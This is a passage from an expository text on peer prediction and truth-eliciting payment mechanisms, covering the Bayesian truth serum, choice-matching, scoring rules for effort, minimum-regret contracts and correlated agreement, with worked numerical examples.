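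Paying experts for agreement can also stop them from reporting an answer they both know is right. In an example from Waggoner and Chen, three cases have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The right answer is A in the 40% case and B in the other two. The first expert always knows the answer but cannot tell the two B cases apart. The second expert recognises only the 25% case, and otherwise thinks A is slightly more likely than B.

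If the second expert is honest, he says B only in the 25% case. When the first expert knows that the answer is B, she therefore thinks there is a 58% chance that he will say A, so she says A too. Since she now always says A, he does best to always say A as well. Both experts therefore report A even in the 25% case, when both are certain that the answer is B.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec introduced the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each expert answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the sample will choose each answer. An expert who chose answer $k$ receives the score

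$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}\;+\;\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of the sample that chose answer $j$, $y_j$ is the expert's prediction of that share, and $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.

The first part, the *information score*, is positive if the expert's answer is more common than the sample predicted. The second part, the *prediction score*, is a logarithmic scoring rule for his prediction. It is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

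Suppose 30% of the sample answer yes to a question, and everyone predicted 20%. The information score is ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 for a yes and ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13 for a no. The error in the shared prediction subtracts 0.03 from each person's score, so the totals are 0.38 for those who said yes and −0.16 for those who said no. Weighted by group size, the totals always add up to zero under this formula. Yes scores higher, even though most people said no, because it is more common than people predicted.

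An expert expects his honest answer to be more common than predicted because his own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. People who hold an opinion therefore think it is more common than other people do. The average prediction includes predictions from people who disagree with him, so he expects it to underestimate how common his answer is.

In the camera example, with the original prior and a very large number of buyers, satisfied buyers predict that 76% will be satisfied and dissatisfied buyers predict 34%. The information scores are then:

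| | Camera is good | Camera is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of buyers who are satisfied | 80% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of predictions of that share | 65% | 37% |
| Score for answering "satisfied" | 0.21 | −1.30 |
| Score for answering "dissatisfied" | −0.37 | 0.41 |

A satisfied buyer believes with probability 0.95 that the camera is good. He expects an information score of 0.13 if he is honest and −0.33 if he lies. A dissatisfied buyer believes with probability 0.34 that the camera is good, so he expects 0.14 if he is honest and −0.79 if he lies. The principal can compute the scores from the buyers' reports without knowing any of the probabilities in the example.

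### Why the serum works

The intuition above is not quite a proof, because it does not compare the honest answer with every possible lie. A fuller argument treats the true distribution of opinions in the population, $\omega$, as the unknown outcome.

1. Suppose all the other experts are honest and the sample is very large. The share that chooses answer $j$ is then $\Pr(j\mid\omega)$, and an expert with signal $i$ predicts that this share will be $\Pr(j\mid i)$.
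2. By Bayes' rule, $\Pr(j\mid i)/\Pr(j)=\Pr(i\mid j)/\Pr(i)$. The principal can therefore use other people's predictions about answer $j$ to work out what someone with signal $j$ would predict about them.
3. Take an expert with signal $k$ who predicts honestly but answers $j$. Apart from terms that he cannot affect, his total score is
$$\ln\Pr(\omega\mid j)\;-\;\sum_i \bar x_i\ln\frac{\Pr(i\mid j)}{\Pr(i\mid k)}.$$
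4. If he answers honestly, $j=k$ and the sum is zero. He is left with $\ln\Pr(\omega\mid k)$, the logarithmic score for his true belief about the whole distribution of opinions.
5. If he lies, the first term falls on average, because it scores him on someone else's belief about $\omega$. The sum gives him something back, equal to the average loss from using the wrong belief to predict one other person's opinion. This is less than he lost, since one person's opinion is only a noisy sign of the whole distribution.

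A satisfied buyer who calls himself dissatisfied loses 0.84 on the first term and gets back 0.38, a net loss of 0.46. This is the difference between the 0.13 and −0.33 above.

Prelec's theorem is that honest answers and predictions form a strict Nash equilibrium if the sample is infinite and the experts share a common prior, which the principal need not know. Each expert must also treat his own opinion as one random draw from the population. Two experts must have the same beliefs if and only if they have the same opinion.

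Step 4 also shows that the serum ranks experts: those who assigned the most probability to the true distribution of opinions score best. If the camera is good, satisfied buyers score 0.20 and dissatisfied ones score −0.82.

Prelec (2019), in *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research*, uses the same comparison to look for correct answers to factual questions. In one survey, 67% of respondents wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but respondents had predicted that 77% would. The correct answer, no, was more common than predicted.

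### How large is large enough?

In a small sample, the serum can fail to make honest reporting an equilibrium. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, consider three buyers with the same beliefs as in the camera example. If the other two are honest, a satisfied buyer expects a total score of −0.45 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming to be dissatisfied.

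The trouble comes from estimating the shares with so few people. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the finite version of the serum adds one imaginary vote for each answer. With three buyers, it scores each of them using only one other buyer's real vote at a time. If that other buyer is satisfied, the estimated share of satisfied buyers is 2/3, but he predicted 0.76. If he is dissatisfied, the estimate is 1/3, but he predicted 0.34. Either way, "satisfied" looks less common than predicted, so everyone does better by answering "dissatisfied".

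The number of experts needed depends on the prior, so a principal who uses the serum because she doesn't know the prior cannot be sure that she has enough experts. An expert can also lose an unlimited amount by predicting that nobody will give some answer, because the score then includes the logarithm of zero.

### A serum for three or more experts

Witkowski and Parkes solve both problems for questions with two possible answers. Their robust Bayesian truth serum asks for the same two reports. To score expert 1, the principal uses expert 2's prediction and expert 3's signal:

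1. She takes expert 2's prediction of the share of satisfied buyers.
2. She moves it up if expert 1 reports that he is satisfied and down by the same amount if he reports that he is not. The amount is the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.
3. She uses the quadratic rule to score the shifted prediction as a forecast of expert 3's signal.
4. She adds a quadratic score for expert 1's own prediction, also against expert 3's signal.

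She scores the other experts in the same way, with the roles rotated.

The quadratic rule penalises the squared distance between an expert's forecast and his true belief, so he prefers whichever of any two forecasts is closer to that belief. The logarithmic rule does not have this property.

To see which forecast is nearer, imagine that expert 1 knew expert 2's signal. An honest prediction from expert 2 is the correct belief for someone who has seen only that signal. If expert 1 is satisfied, his additional evidence raises the belief above expert 2's prediction, and if he is dissatisfied, it lowers it:

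| | Expert 2 satisfied | Expert 2 dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 2's prediction | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Prediction moved up | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Prediction moved down | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Correct belief if expert 1 is satisfied | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Correct belief if expert 1 is dissatisfied | 0.66 | 0.17 |

The two shifted predictions are equally far from expert 2's prediction, so the one on the same side as the correct belief is nearer to that belief. Expert 1 therefore does better by reporting honestly whichever signal expert 2 saw, and doesn't need to know which it was. On average, a satisfied expert earns 0.79 from an honest signal report and 0.66 from a false one. The proof doesn't depend on the sample size, so three experts are enough.

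Each expert's total lies between 0 and 2, so nobody owes the principal money. With at least four experts, she can also fix her total spending in advance. She leaves out one expert at random, scores the others, and gives the one she left out whatever remains of the budget. This preserves the incentives as long as nobody knows beforehand who will be left out.

The method works only for questions with two answers. In 2013, Radanovic and Faltings developed a version for questions with more than two answers. According to Prelec, it penalises differences between the predictions of experts who give the same answer.

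### When the experts do not share a prior

The Bayesian truth serum and its robust version still assume that the experts agree on the prior. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, Witkowski and Parkes drop this assumption by asking each expert, here a buyer, for a belief before and after he tries the product.

Suppose that before trying a camera, a buyer thinks another buyer will be satisfied with probability 0.59. His camera takes poor pictures, and he lowers this to 0.34. The principal sees that his belief has fallen and infers that he is dissatisfied. Under mild conditions this inference is safe, because a good experience would have raised his belief, whatever his prior.

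The principal scores both of the buyer's beliefs against the signal she inferred from another buyer's pair of beliefs. Under the quadratic rule from the robust serum, he receives 1.40 if the other buyer was satisfied and 1.54 if not. The signal she infers from his own beliefs doesn't affect his payment, because she uses it only to score someone else. He therefore has no reason to distort either belief. He also doesn't need to know the other buyer's prior, provided he expects that buyer to report honestly.

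He must report his starting belief before he tries the camera. Otherwise he could honestly report 0.34 afterward but invent a lower starting belief, and the principal would infer that he was satisfied. Travel sites can ask customers for a belief when they book and again after their stay, and a journal can ask reviewers after they read the abstract and again after they read the paper. The method does not suit opinion polls, because people already hold their opinions before the pollster reaches them.

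Many buyers would find it easier to report a signal than a second probability, so the principal can ask for the signal and calculate the second belief as a weighted average of the buyer's first belief and his signal, counting a good experience as 1 and a bad one as 0. With a 40% weight on the signal, a first belief of 0.59 becomes 0.75 after a good experience and 0.35 after a bad one, close to the true 0.76 and 0.34. The principal scores only this calculated belief.

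If the principal gives the signal too much weight, a buyer may do better to report the same experience whatever happens and adjust the first belief he reports to compensate. Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is best if the weight is at most twice the difference between the buyer's two possible later beliefs. The limit is about 85% in the camera example, but only 11% in the restaurant example, where one meal tells a customer little about the next. The principal therefore has to know the smallest change that one experience could make to anyone's belief. She doesn't need to know this if she asks for both beliefs directly.

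### Choice-matching

Questions often have more than two answers, and the principal cannot always reach people before they form an opinion. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues propose a method for such cases in *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (2019), which is also easier to explain.

A firm asks people to rate a new product from 1 to 5 and to predict how many others will choose each rating. It scores everyone's predictions with a strictly proper rule. Each person receives a weighted average of his own prediction score and the average prediction score of the others who gave the same rating.

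An expert's own prediction score gives him a reason to predict honestly, and the group's score gives him a reason to rate honestly. He thinks his own prediction is the best, and people who share his opinion will make the same prediction. If everyone else is honest, he can join them by giving his honest rating.

Suppose the firm asks buyers of the camera only whether they are satisfied, and scores the predicted share of satisfied buyers by its squared error. A satisfied buyer who says he is dissatisfied joins a group that predicts 34% instead of 76%. He expects this to lower the group's score by about 0.18. If the group's score has a weight of one half, he expects the lie to lower his own score by about 0.09.

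The firm pays a person according to this formula only if every possible rating was chosen by at least one other person, and otherwise pays him nothing. He cannot affect this condition with his own rating, so it doesn't change his incentive to be honest. But every answer must have some chance of being someone's honest choice, so the method does not suit questions with a continuous range of answers.

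With five ratings, the firm needs at least seven people. With only six, the formula would apply only when the other five had each chosen a different rating. Everyone would then predict 20% for each rating, so their predictions would not reveal their opinions.

The method assumes a common prior, though the firm does not need to know it. In principle, people with the same opinion should make identical predictions, but the proof allows some variation. With the logarithmic rule, for example, the proof still holds as long as a person's belief is closer to the beliefs of people who share his opinion than to the beliefs of people who do not.

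Problems arise when everyone already knows how common each answer is. If people are asked whether they are men or women, both groups may predict an even split, so nobody loses anything by joining the wrong group. Cvitanić and colleagues suggest combining such a question with one whose answers are less predictable. For example, people could report both their gender and their favourite drink, and predict how common each combination is.

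In a large survey, most people don't have to make predictions. They can choose an answer and receive the average prediction score of the people who gave the same answer and did make predictions. The firm can also replace the predictions with another task, such as choosing between products, if people with different opinions would choose differently.

### Which payments depend only on the truth?

A principal may wonder whether a further requirement would single out one of the many possible methods. For an individual forecaster, one such requirement is *locality*, which means that the payment depends only on the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred.

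The quadratic rule is not local when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives probability 0.5 to the outcome that occurs. Under the version $2x_j-\sum_k x_k^2$, he earns 0.625 if he split the rest equally between two other outcomes, and 0.5 if he gave it all to one. The logarithmic rule pays the same in both cases. With at least three outcomes, it is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale and added constants.

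Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, extend this idea to several experts. They assume infinitely many experts who share a prior that the principal does not know, and treat the true distribution of signals as the outcome. In their version of locality, an expert's payment in the honest equilibrium may depend on how common each signal is and on the probabilities that experts with each signal gave to the true distribution, but not on the probabilities they gave to other distributions.

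They prove that, under some further conditions, the payment must be a multiple of

$$\ln\Pr(\omega\mid k)\;-\;\text{the average of the same logarithm over all experts}.$$

An honest expert earns exactly this amount under Prelec's serum. The further conditions are that the payments add up to zero and vary smoothly, that there are at least three possible distributions, and that a third group's beliefs do not affect how two other groups' beliefs interact in determining the gap between those two groups' payments. Without this last condition, other formulas are possible, and Cvitanić and colleagues construct one.

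Even without it, however, any local payment that makes honesty strictly best must rank the experts in the same order as the serum. In the camera example, let $D_G$ be how much more satisfied buyers earn than dissatisfied ones if the camera is good, and let $D_B$ be the same difference if it is bad. If neither group wants to imitate the other, then

$$0.95\,D_G+0.05\,D_B>0,\qquad 0.34\,D_G+0.66\,D_B<0.$$

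Both inequalities can hold only if $D_G$ is positive and $D_B$ is negative. The buyers who gave the truth a higher probability therefore earn more in either case.

The principal could produce local payments in other ways, but she would generally have to ask each expert to list every possible distribution of opinions and give a probability for each. With the serum, she asks each expert only for his answer and his prediction of the share of experts who will give each answer.

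Locality is a reasonable requirement if the principal wants to identify the best-informed experts as well as get honest answers. Cvitanić and colleagues note that it suits elections and market research, where she wants to know the distribution of opinions. It is less compelling if she asks economists whether inflation will be high, since the best predictors of their colleagues' answers may not be the best predictors of inflation. A principal who wants only honesty can use the robust serum or choice-matching instead. She may have to, because Cvitanić and colleagues prove that with a finite number of experts, no payment can both satisfy their conditions and add up to zero.

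## How can experts be paid to acquire useful information?

So far, the experts already had their signals, and the payments only had to make them report honestly. But testing a product or reading a paper takes effort, and an expert who skips the work can still send in a report. For example, users of the news site Slashdot earn points for rating comments. According to Miller and colleagues, Slashdot's staff noticed that some users entered ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments, and called this "vote dumping".

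Strictly proper scoring rules already reward effort to some extent, because they pay more for greater expertise as well as for honesty. *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules* uses this property. The principal has to make the extra pay for expertise larger than the cost of the work needed to gain it.

### Scaling the score

In the product-rating example, an expert who hasn't tried the product believes that an honest reference expert will report h with probability 0.65. This is just above 0.63, the probability at which reporting h and reporting l earn the same on average under the logarithmic rule, so if he doesn't try the product, he does better to report h. That earns −0.656 on average, while trying the product and reporting honestly earns −0.632. The gain is only 0.024, because trying the product changes his report only if he sees l.

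Miller and colleagues multiply every payment by a constant $\alpha$. Let $Z_1$ be the average score for observing a signal and reporting it honestly, $Z_0$ the best average score without a signal, and $c$ the cost of observing one. The expert does the work if

$$\alpha\,(Z_1-Z_0)>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha>\frac{c}{Z_1-Z_0}.$$

If trying the product costs 1, the multiplier has to be above 41.5. In the restaurant example, it has to be about 400.

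As with any proper rule, honest reporting is still optimal after the payments are multiplied. The multiplication raises an expert's loss from reporting h after seeing l from 0.07 to 2.9. As before, this assumes the reference expert also does the work and reports honestly.

The multiplier can also control how much work an expert does. Suppose he can try the product as often as he likes at a cost of 1 each time, and either reports all his results or reports that he has none. The first trial raises his expected score by 0.0152, the second by 0.0118 and the third by 0.0092. He tries the product exactly once if the multiplier is between about 66 and 85, and more than once if it is larger. A principal who uses a large multiplier to outweigh a seller's bribes may therefore pay for more testing than she wants.

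Miller and colleagues also compare scoring rules for signals with normally distributed errors. When the rules are scaled to produce the same effort, payments have about a fifth less variance under the logarithmic rule than under the quadratic rule, but the logarithmic rule puts no limit on what an expert can lose.

### What the work costs the principal

If experts cannot lose money, the principal has to pay much more than the work costs. Under the scaled logarithmic rule, with a constant added so that no payment is negative, she pays about 25 on average for a trial that costs the expert 1.

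The principal can do better by paying only when two reports agree. The cheapest such prizes are 8.75 for agreement on h and 16.25 for agreement on l, which cost her 6.69 on average. An expert who always says h, or always says l, earns 5.69 without trying the product, so an honest expert has to earn 1 more. If experts could pay an entry fee of 5.69, the principal's net cost would fall to 1.

In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) studies this problem when there are two possible states of the world and harder work makes an expert's signal more accurate. The cheapest contract pays an expert only if all the reports match. It has to deter experts from shirking and misreporting at the same time, which usually makes it more expensive than a contract for signals the principal can verify.

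Suppose the two states are equally likely, and raising an expert's accuracy from 50% to 50% plus $e$ costs him $e^2/2$. An accuracy of 80% then costs him 0.045. To get 80% accuracy from each of two experts, the principal has to pay each of them 0.34 on average, compared with 0.24 if she could observe the state. If she asks the second expert for only 60% accuracy, her total average payment rises from 0.68 to 0.93, because his reports are a poor check on the first expert's.

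The US National Science Foundation tried a similar idea in 2013. Applicants to one programme reviewed each other's proposals, and the programme adjusted the ranking of each applicant's own proposal according to how well the applicant's reviews of others matched the overall ranking.

If payments are capped, the principal cannot keep scaling them up, so the shape of the scoring rule matters. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* considers one expert, an observable outcome, and payments between 0 and 1. The rule that gives the strongest incentive to research a yes/no event has a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at the prior. The same holds for a risk-averse expert after a transformation of the payments.

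If the prior is 0.5, this rule is the earlier one that pays 1 for ranking the right outcome first. Suppose research would move the expert's belief to 0.3 or 0.7. Doing the research would raise his expected payment from 0.5 to 0.7 under this rule, but only from 0.75 to 0.79 under the quadratic rule. The principal can mix in a small quadratic score to give him a strict incentive to report his exact belief.

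Random variation in the scores also matters if experts compete for prizes. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* defines a score's *sensitivity* as the rate at which its average rises with effort, divided by its standard deviation. When scores are normally distributed and prizes depend on rank, a more sensitive score produces the same effort for less money. Paying in lottery tickets often makes the score less sensitive.

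### Equal pay for useful and useless discoveries

A principal who acts on the reports would like to pay the most for discoveries that change her decision. Suppose she expects action A to be worth 10 and action B to be worth 6. An expert can do research with three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Value of A | Value of B | Expert's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50% | 10 | 6 | 50 |
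| A is bad | 25% | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| A is very good | 25% | 18 | 2 | 162 |

The payments follow the earlier rule, "report times utility, minus half the report squared". An expert who discovers that A is bad saves the principal from a serious mistake but earns no more than one who discovers nothing, because the best action is worth 10 in both cases.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that under every proper decision scoring rule for several experts, two signals must earn an expert the same expected payment if they lead to the same beliefs about the other experts' signals and the same expected utility after each of those signals. This holds even if one signal changes the decision and the other changes nothing.

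A bonus for changing the principal's mind would distort the expert's advice. Suppose the expert owns a 10% share and gets an extra 1 if the principal switches from A to B. If he discovers nothing new, he expects 1 from recommending A and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 from recommending B, so he recommends B even though it is the worse action.

A prediction market can pay experts for moving the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an expert who correctly lowers a forecast from 0.5 to 0.1 expects to earn 0.16, and one who agrees with the current forecast earns nothing. But this scheme fails when the forecasts determine which action is taken, as in the hiring example.

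### Paying for the value of information

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each expert according to the *ex ante* value of his signal, which is what the principal would pay to learn the signal before she knows what it is. In the example, she expects 10 without the research and 12 with it, so the research is worth 2. She can pay in money or shares. An expert whose signal could never help her gets nothing.

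The value of one expert's signal may depend on what the others know. In the machine example, inspecting one part is worth nothing on its own, because the principal would buy a finished machine whatever the expert found. If the principal also learns about the other part, the inspection raises her expected utility from 6 to 8, so it is worth 2. The same is true of the other inspection. Paying each expert 2 would cost her 4 for a total gain of 2, so she can pay only a fraction of each inspection's value.

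To calculate the values, she has to know what each expert might discover and how likely each discovery is. A fixed fee also gives an expert no reason to do the research if she cannot tell whether he did it.

Shares give an expert a reason to do research. With a 10% share, the expert in the table expects 1 if he recommends A without research and 1.2 if he does the research first, so he does it if it costs him less than 0.2. The 0.2 is his average gain over the discoveries he might make, and it equals 10% of what the research is worth to the principal.

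This depends on the number of shares being fixed. Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 6 or 14, and another action, C, is equally likely to be worth 0 or 11. The expert has time to investigate only one. Finding out about A is useless, because the principal would choose A in either case. Finding out about C raises her expected utility by 0.5. But under the rule in the table, the expert's expected payment rises by 8 if he investigates A and only 5.25 if he investigates C, because he buys more shares when he learns they are valuable. With a fixed 10% share, he gains nothing from investigating A and 0.05 from investigating C.

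According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, fixed shares are the only payments that reward good recommendations without ever making an expert prefer irrelevant to relevant research.

### Minimum-regret contracts

*Minimum-Regret Contracts* studies how large the shares should be when the principal doesn't know what evidence the experts can obtain or what it costs them. The experts know both things about one another. Each decides what research to do, if any, and they submit a joint report.

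Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the result with an ideal solution in which the principal knows everything the experts know and controls what they do. She would then choose the research with the highest value after costs, and would only reimburse those costs. Her *regret* is how much less she keeps after paying the experts than she would in the ideal solution. All values are gains over what she could get without advice.

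Suppose she gives each of $n$ experts $1/(n+1)$ of the profit, which leaves her with the same share as each of them. Let $v^*$ be the gross value of the ideal research and $c^*$ its total cost. Her regret is then at most $\frac{n}{n+1}v^*$ in at least one equilibrium, for the following reasons:

1. If the experts' research is worth $v$ and expert $i$ spends $c_i$, he earns $v/(n+1)-c_i$.
2. Consider the research plan with the highest value of $v-(n+1)\sum_i c_i$. If one expert changes only his own research, this quantity changes by $n+1$ times the change in his profit. Since it is already as high as possible, he cannot gain, so the plan is an equilibrium.
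3. The ideal research cannot score higher on this measure, so the equilibrium research is worth at least $v^*-(n+1)c^*$.
4. The principal keeps $1/(n+1)$ of that, which is at least $v^*/(n+1)-c^*$. In the ideal solution she would have $v^*-c^*$. The difference is at most $\frac{n}{n+1}v^*$.

### One expert and three experts

With one expert, the principal gives away half the profit. Suppose there is one piece of research he could do, and it is worth 100. If it costs him 20, he does it and she keeps 50. She would have 80 in the ideal solution, so her regret is 30. The two worst cases are research that is free, because she pays for something she could have had for nothing, and research that costs slightly more than the expert's share, because he does not do it:

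| Expert's share | Regret if the research is free | Regret if it costs slightly more than his share |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | almost 70 |
| 50% | 50 | almost 50 |
| 70% | 70 | almost 30 |

A share of 50% makes the larger of the two as small as possible.

With three experts, each gets 25% and the principal keeps the other 25%. If the research is free, her regret is 75. If only one expert can do the research and it costs him slightly more than 25, he does not do it, and her regret is almost 75. But if all three must contribute at a cost of 20 each, they do, and her regret is 40 − 25 = 15.

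No other payment scheme based on the joint report and the outcome guarantees lower regret. Suppose a scheme kept regret below 75 in every case. It would have to pay each expert more than 25 for a report worth 100, because he might be the only one who can do the research, and it might cost him just over 25. The principal cannot tell who contributed, so she would have to pay all three experts more than 25 each. Her regret would then be more than 75 if the research were free. Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that only equal fixed shares achieve the best guarantee, though payments may differ after outcomes that the report ruled out.

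The guarantee is weak, especially with many experts. With ten, the principal could lose up to 91% of the gross value. The guarantee also does not ensure her any fixed fraction of the ideal net gain, because she does not know what the research costs. If research worth 100 costs 99, she would have to offer an expert almost the whole profit to get it done, but she would not want to offer that much for cheap research.

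### The best equilibrium and the worst

The bound applies to the equilibrium that is best for the principal. This is not a problem with a single expert, because he chooses the research that earns him the most. With several experts, everyone learning nothing can also be an equilibrium.

Suppose each inspection in the machine example costs 0.1, and the principal gives each of the two experts a third of her gain over the 6 she can get without advice. If both inspect their parts, the gain is 2, so each expert earns 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57. The principal keeps 0.67, compared with 1.80 in the ideal solution, so her regret is 1.13, within the bound of 1.33. But if each expert expects the other not to inspect, neither will, because a single inspection costs 0.1 and produces no gain. The principal's regret is then 1.80.

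Both experts would prefer the equilibrium in which they work. More generally, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if an equilibrium violates the bound, every expert would earn more if they all carried out the ideal research. This gives the experts a reason to coordinate if they can talk to each other, but the ideal research may not be an equilibrium.

### What the principal gains from knowing more

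The principal can get a better guarantee if she knows something about the costs. If a single expert can do research that costs at most 1% of its value, giving him a 10% share guarantees her at least 81% of that value, even if he chooses other research instead.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider experts who can all obtain the same kinds of evidence at the same cost, in cases where each piece is either essential or redundant. With three experts, the best shares are about 35%, 18% and 12%, even though the experts are identical, and regret is at most 65% of the gross value instead of 75%. Suppose the gross value is 100. If the decision requires only one piece of evidence, the expert with the largest share can afford to obtain it if it costs up to 35. If it requires three pieces, the research is worth doing only if each costs less than about 33, so the principal loses less by giving the other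 experts smaller shares. Azrieli also finds that identical experts should usually get unequal pay, because two experts with accuracies of 7/8 and 5/8 are more useful than two with accuracies of 3/4.

*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) studies a principal who can offer a single agent a menu of contracts but knows only the range of his possible costs. If a principal deals with the same expert repeatedly, she may be able to learn which payments work. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (2025) studies this learning problem for scoring rules.

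When one expert is enough, the principal can make experts compete for the job. *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2014) combines a scoring rule with an auction to obtain a probability forecast. The best expert does the research, and the principal does as well on average as if she employed the second-best expert herself. She pays only one expert, so the method does not help when each expert can supply only part of the evidence, as in the machine example.

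## How can dishonest equilibria be made less attractive?

Payments can make it worthwhile for an expert to do the work and report honestly when the others do so too. But in the product-rating example, always reporting h is also an equilibrium, and under the logarithmic rule it pays each expert −0.34, against −0.63 for honesty. Multiplying the scores to pay for effort widens this gap. With a multiplier of 41.5, roughly what it takes to cover a cost of 1 for trying the product, experts who always report h without trying it are each better off by about 13 than if they all tried it and reported honestly.

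With two experts, one task and two possible signals, if honest reporting of signals is an equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium pays more. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof of this by Jurca and Faltings. When the signals are positively correlated, an expert is paid most for matching the reference expert's report, whichever report that is. The largest of the four possible payments is therefore for agreement on one of the two answers. Experts who always give that answer earn the largest payment every time, while honest experts earn an average of all four.

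Asking experts to predict each other's reports does not by itself make dishonest equilibria less attractive. Under the robust Bayesian truth serum, buyers who all say that they are satisfied, and predict that everyone else will say so, earn the maximum score of 2. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett found a single-task payment rule under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium, but *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that using it requires the principal to know the full common prior.

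### Equilibria that only rename the signals

Some dishonest equilibria are harder to remove. Suppose everyone reports l after seeing h, and h after seeing l. A principal who does not know the prior cannot distinguish these reports from honest ones in a world where the two signals are swapped. If her payments make honesty an equilibrium in that world, then it is also an equilibrium in this one for everyone to swap their reports.

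If her payments are set so that an expert can never raise their expected payment by processing a signal before reporting it, she can't make swapping pay less than honesty either. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) gives a short proof. Swapping the names can't raise the expected payment, and neither can swapping them back, so the expected payment must be the same in both cases.

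In the product-rating example, a principal who knows the prior would notice that only 35% of the reports were h instead of 65%. Shnayder and colleagues think that swapping is unlikely in practice, because experts would have to coordinate on it and would gain nothing. Swapped reports would also contain all the information, so the principal could learn how to read them from a few ratings by someone she trusts.

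### Comparing answers across tasks

If experts rate several products, the principal can detect constant answers by comparing their reports on different products. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, introduced a payment of this kind for questions with two answers. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Two experts both rate product A. One of them also rates product B, and the other also rates product C.
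2. Each expert receives 1 if their reports on A agree.
3. Each pays 1 if the first expert's report on B agrees with the second expert's report on C.

Two experts who always report h receive 1 and pay 1, so they earn nothing. Experts who toss coins also earn zero on average, because their reports match as often on the same product as on different products.

With the signals from the product-rating example, two honest experts who rate the same product agree with probability 0.625. If they rate different products, they agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. An honest expert therefore earns 0.625 − 0.545 = 0.08 on average.

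Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that doing the work and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This holds even if some experts are more accurate than others and experts can change strategy from task to task. They assume that everyone who does the work is at least as accurate as a coin toss, and that experts do not know who their reference expert is.

The payment is small if one answer is very common. Suppose people who check images for offensive content are right 80% of the time. Honest work earns them 0.18 per image if half the images are offensive, but only 0.034 if 5% are, so the principal has to scale up the payments to compensate them for the effort of looking.

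Dasgupta and Ghosh add that honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that each task has a trusted rater who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The principal doesn't need to know who the trusted raters are. If all the other experts give constant answers, an expert earns nothing from them whatever he does, but he can earn something from a trusted rater by being honest. Joint swapping seems to be an exception, because an expert among swappers still does better to swap unless his reference expert is honest at least half the time.

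### More than two answers

With more answers, this payment can reward experts for being vague. Suppose people label the emotion in photographs of faces. The table gives the probability of each pair of impressions for the same face:

| | Second person: joyful | Second person: happy | Second person: sad |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: joyful | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| First person: happy | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
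| First person: sad | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

When both people label honestly, they agree with probability 0.66 on the same face and 0.375 on different faces, so each earns the difference, 0.285. If both also say "happy" for joyful faces, those probabilities rise to 0.84 and 0.5, and each earns 0.34. The principal then pays more for labels that no longer distinguish joyful faces from happy ones.

Rewarding simple agreement is safe only if an expert who sees one signal has reason to think a colleague is less likely to see any other signal. Shnayder and colleagues checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of the questions with more than three. For example, a grader who gives an essay 2 out of 5 often expects a colleague to give it 3.

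Their *correlated agreement* mechanism corrects the payment by counting two different answers as a match if they are positively correlated. For signals $i$ and $j$, let

$$\Delta_{ij}=\Pr(i,j)-\Pr(i)\Pr(j),$$

which is how much more often the pair occurs on the same task than on different tasks. The principal counts $i$ and $j$ as a match if $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive. She then pays for a match on a shared task and subtracts a match across tasks, as before.

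An honest pair of strategies earns the sum of all the positive $\Delta_{ij}$. Any other pair earns a sum of some of the $\Delta_{ij}$, or an average of such sums, which cannot exceed the sum of the positive ones. If either expert ignores his signal, the payment is zero, because every row and column of $\Delta$ adds up to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call such a mechanism *informed-truthful*, meaning that no strategies pay more than honesty and any in which someone ignores his signal pay less.

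In the example, "joyful" and "happy" now match, so people no longer gain by merging the two labels. Honest and vague labels both earn 0.34. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two signals have the same pattern of matches, but here "joyful" and "happy" have the same pattern.

The principal must know which pairs of signals are positively correlated, but she doesn't need to know how strongly. If there are many tasks, she can estimate which pairs these are from the reports, and honesty is then approximately as good as any other strategy.

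### Paying for mutual information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, describe a general principle from their earlier work. The principal pays each expert the *mutual information* between his report and a colleague's, which measures how much one report tells her about the other. One such measure is

$$\sum_{i,j}\big|\Pr(i,j)-\Pr(i)\Pr(j)\big| .$$

The mutual information between the experts' reports is zero if the reports are independent. When the experts are honest, it is 0.16 in the product-rating example and 0.68 in the faces example, exactly twice what correlated agreement pays them.

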